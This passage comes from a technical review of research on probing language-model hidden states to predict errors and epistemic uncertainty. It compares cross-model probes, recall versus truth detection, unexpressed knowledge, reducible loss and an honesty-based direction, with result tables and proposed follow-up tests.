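A more demanding test would give the model a choice that involves no words of doubt, such as whether to answer a question or hand it to a person for a small penalty. If steering along the probe directions made the model hand over more questions, and steering equally hard in random directions did not, the probe directions would affect more than the model's choice of words.

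### Another model's hidden states

Some questions are hard for every model, so a probe could predict a model's errors from question difficulty without using anything specific to that model. In that case, a probe trained on a different model's hidden states should predict those errors just as well.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. The target was Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Each probe used the hidden state at the last token of the question, taken from the target itself, from one of the other two models, or from a model that only turns text into vectors. Three datasets contained factual questions and two contained mathematics questions.

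On the full test sets, the target's own hidden states had little or no advantage. The first two columns of figures show the target's own AUROC minus the best AUROC from any other model, as a range over the three factual datasets:

| Target | All questions | Questions where the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 |
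| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 |

Gemma's lead on the full sets may only mean that its hidden states represent questions better, since they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was masking an advantage of the target model's own hidden states over another model's. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so information about one model's success also predicts the other's. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. On these questions, the target's own hidden states had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. On mathematics, they had no consistent advantage on either the full set of questions or this subset.

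The leads are small, and the probes were poor on these questions. The paper also gives each lead as a share of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. Gemma's lead of 0.034 on TriviaQA was 6.8% of that gap, so the outside probe's AUROC was about 0.50 and that of Gemma's own probe was about 0.53. The same calculation gives AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57 for the targets' own probes in all nine cases. These figures are averages over layers. At the best layer, the leads were 0.030 to 0.081, but the AUROCs were still below 0.60.

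Testing on disagreements also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. One model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so a probe that uses the other model's knowledge of the answer will rank the target's wrong answers above its right ones. This exaggerates the lead over the outside probes. The result still supports the conclusion that hidden states contain some information specific to each model, because without such information the outside probes would not be at a disadvantage.

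The factual advantage first appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. This is consistent with each model retrieving facts from its own memory. In mathematics, difficulty seems to depend mostly on the problem, which any of the models can assess. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept much of their performance on facts and on one of the two mathematics datasets, so the probes partly detect how familiar the subject is.

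These probes used only the question. A probe that also uses the answer could capture more information about the model's own state, but Srey and colleagues successfully scored one Qwen model's text using the internals of a smaller Qwen model, which gives some reason to doubt this.

### Recall or truth

If the model-specific part of the signal comes from looking up facts, a probe may detect whether a lookup succeeded but not whether the result is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that this happens in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together in its training text. Like the correct answer, Honolulu, this comes from something the model learned about Obama, whereas for a name that was rare in that text, the model can only guess a plausible city.

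Researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences that each contained a name. They then stopped each model from attending to the name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They counted a wrong answer as an associated error if it depended on the name more than right answers did on average, and as an unassociated error otherwise.

| | Right answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
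|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

For Llama, existing detectors separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to refuse questions that led to one kind of error while still answering the questions it got right. It learned to refuse 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated errors.

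A good overall AUROC can hide this weakness, because it is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.60 on them and 0.90 on the others would have 0.85 overall. Associated errors make up a larger share of the errors on more popular subjects. Among the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so almost a third of the errors were of the kind that detectors miss.

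Some of this result follows from the definition of associated errors. Cheang and colleagues counted wrong answers as associated errors only if they depended on the name more than the average right answer does, so a detector that responds to this dependence will tend to score them as right. They acknowledge this overlap for attention, but also report that disrupting the hidden states of the name or of the last token affected associated errors and right answers in similar ways. At least one detector still found some difference, with an AUROC of 0.69. The results support the claim that truth is much harder to detect than recall in these models, but do not show that their hidden states contain no information about truth.

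Detecting recall is still useful for estimating uncertainty. A failure to recall is a gap in the model's knowledge, which epistemic uncertainty is supposed to capture. But it is risky to treat a low uncertainty score as evidence that the answer is true.

When the model is given a text, there may be another way to catch such errors. Suppose the text says that a museum has moved from Lyon to Nantes, but the model still answers "Lyon" from memory. It has recalled outdated information successfully. The context-reliance direction in Feature-Gaps could flag this answer as not coming from the text, provided that the direction does measure reliance on context.

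### Knowledge the model does not express

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that hidden states contain more factual knowledge than the model expresses. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and scored every answer with a linear probe. They then paired right answers with wrong answers to the same question and defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

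One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma-2-9B's results:

| Answer | Label | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | right | about 0 | 0.465 |
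| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | 0.002 |

The model's probabilities correctly rank three of the eight pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and the probe correctly ranks all eight.

On average across the three models, the probe ranked a 40% larger share of pairs correctly than the best score based on the model's output. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. The training questions shared no names with the test questions, so the probe could not have learned the facts from its labels.

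The two studies ask different things of a score. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, which removes the effect of difficulty, topic and the popularity of the subject. An uncertainty score has to compare answers to different questions. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| About a famous person | 5 | 3 |
| About an obscure person | 2 | 0 |

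The probe ranks the answers to each question correctly. But if the model gives the wrong answer about the famous person and the right one about the obscure person, the wrong answer gets the higher score. The Volvo example has the same problem. The probe gave the best answer a probability of 0.465, so that answer, judged on its own, would have looked slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

Gekhman and colleagues note that in ordinary error detection, a probe can classify single answers well by detecting the model's uncertainty, without any information about which answer is right. Their own test requires more than detecting uncertainty. The Volvo question also shows that a probe can sometimes succeed despite a strong association, here between "B58" and BMW, although one example is little evidence of how often this happens.

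Using this knowledge is harder than detecting it. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. At least one sampled answer was right for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe failed to pick a right answer for almost half of those questions. Sampling several answers also removes much of the probe's advantage in compute.

### Error that a better model would avoid

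All of these tests use correctness as the target, but the derivation of Feature-Gaps defines epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence between an ideal model's next-token probabilities and the actual model's. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* uses the same quantity, which it calls reducible loss, and approximates the ideal model with a model much stronger than those being tested. For pairs of Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, for example, the stronger model was Qwen2.5-72B.

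This makes it possible to test a hidden-state probe on epistemic uncertainty itself. The probe had to predict the divergence from the reference at particular points in web texts. For comparison, the researchers used the entropy of one model's next-token probabilities and the disagreement between two or three similar models. They measured accuracy with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the target}},$$

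which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. At the largest size in each public family, the results were:

| Models | Disagreement | Entropy | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

The probe came last in every family, and in three of the four it did worse than a constant guess.

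A probe can rank cases correctly and still have a negative $R^2$ if its predictions are on the wrong scale. For example, if the true values are 0, 1 and 2 and a probe predicts 3, 4 and 5, the ranking is perfect but $R^2$ is −12.5. The paper reports rank correlations for entropy and disagreement but not for the probe. The probe also needed a fitted weight for every number in the hidden state, while entropy and disagreement needed only two fitted numbers each, and its training data were 1,152 text positions from only 36 passages. The result may therefore reflect the difficulty of fitting with few examples more than the information in the hidden states.

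The target also differs from correctness. It applies to the next token of a web page, where much of the uncertainty is about which words an author will choose. It can be large even when the model's answer is right, and close to zero when both models make the same mistake. For example, a strong model trained before the museum moved would also output "Lyon", so the target would be small even though the answer is wrong.

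So a probe can predict errors well and reducible loss badly, or the reverse. The poor results are consistent with the AUROCs of 70 to 80 that probes reach on familiar questions, but they mean that a high AUROC is not enough to call a score a measure of epistemic uncertainty in the theoretical sense. Feature-Gaps has not been tested this way. One could test it by comparing its score for each answer with how far the model's predictions diverge from those of a stronger model given the same text.

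### Honesty and sincere mistakes

Bakman and colleagues chose honesty as a feature because language models may sometimes state falsehoods deliberately. Most wrong answers to factual questions are presumably sincere mistakes. Zou and colleagues' distinction between honesty and truthfulness implies that a direction measuring only honesty should not detect such mistakes. Yet the honesty direction performed best on average when each of the three Feature-Gaps directions was used alone.

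The contrast may work by detecting whether the model recognises an answer. If the model recognises "Nantes" as right, the answer fits the instruction to be honest and clashes with the instruction to lie, which should produce a large difference between the hidden states. If the model is guessing, the answer fits both instructions about equally well. But if the model is convinced that the museum is in Lyon, "Lyon" should produce the same pattern as a right answer. If so, the contrast would detect guesses but miss firmly held mistakes, much like the detectors Cheang and colleagues tested.

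This explanation applies most directly to Braun and colleagues' version of the method, which measures the difference between the two runs for every new response. Their appendix allows a comparison with an ordinary linear probe on each benchmark. The table gives average AUROCs over the three models, for one random seed and without length control:

| Benchmark | Honesty only | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
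| TriviaQA | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.6 | 81.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 69.1 | 82.6 |
| SuperGPQA | 56.5 | 74.6 |

On trivia, the honesty score did as well as the linear probe, but it fell 5 points behind when length was controlled for. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, it was not much better than guessing, and its AUROC for Qwen3.5 was 49.5. The linear probe's results show that the hidden states contained information about those errors.

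This pattern is roughly what one would expect if honesty is a better signal of missing facts than of faulty reasoning. After a long chain of reasoning, a model may favour a wrong conclusion as strongly as a right one. Alternatively, an instruction at the start may have little effect after thousands of tokens of reasoning, or the method may have picked a bad layer or the wrong sign, since it chose both using 256 answers.

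Researchers could test this more clearly by asking each question ten times and separating the errors that the model repeats every time from those where its answers vary. If the honesty direction detects recognition, it should perform well on the errors that vary and poorly on those that repeat. Repeating the test with an unrelated pair of instructions, such as to write formally or informally, would show whether the result depends on honesty.
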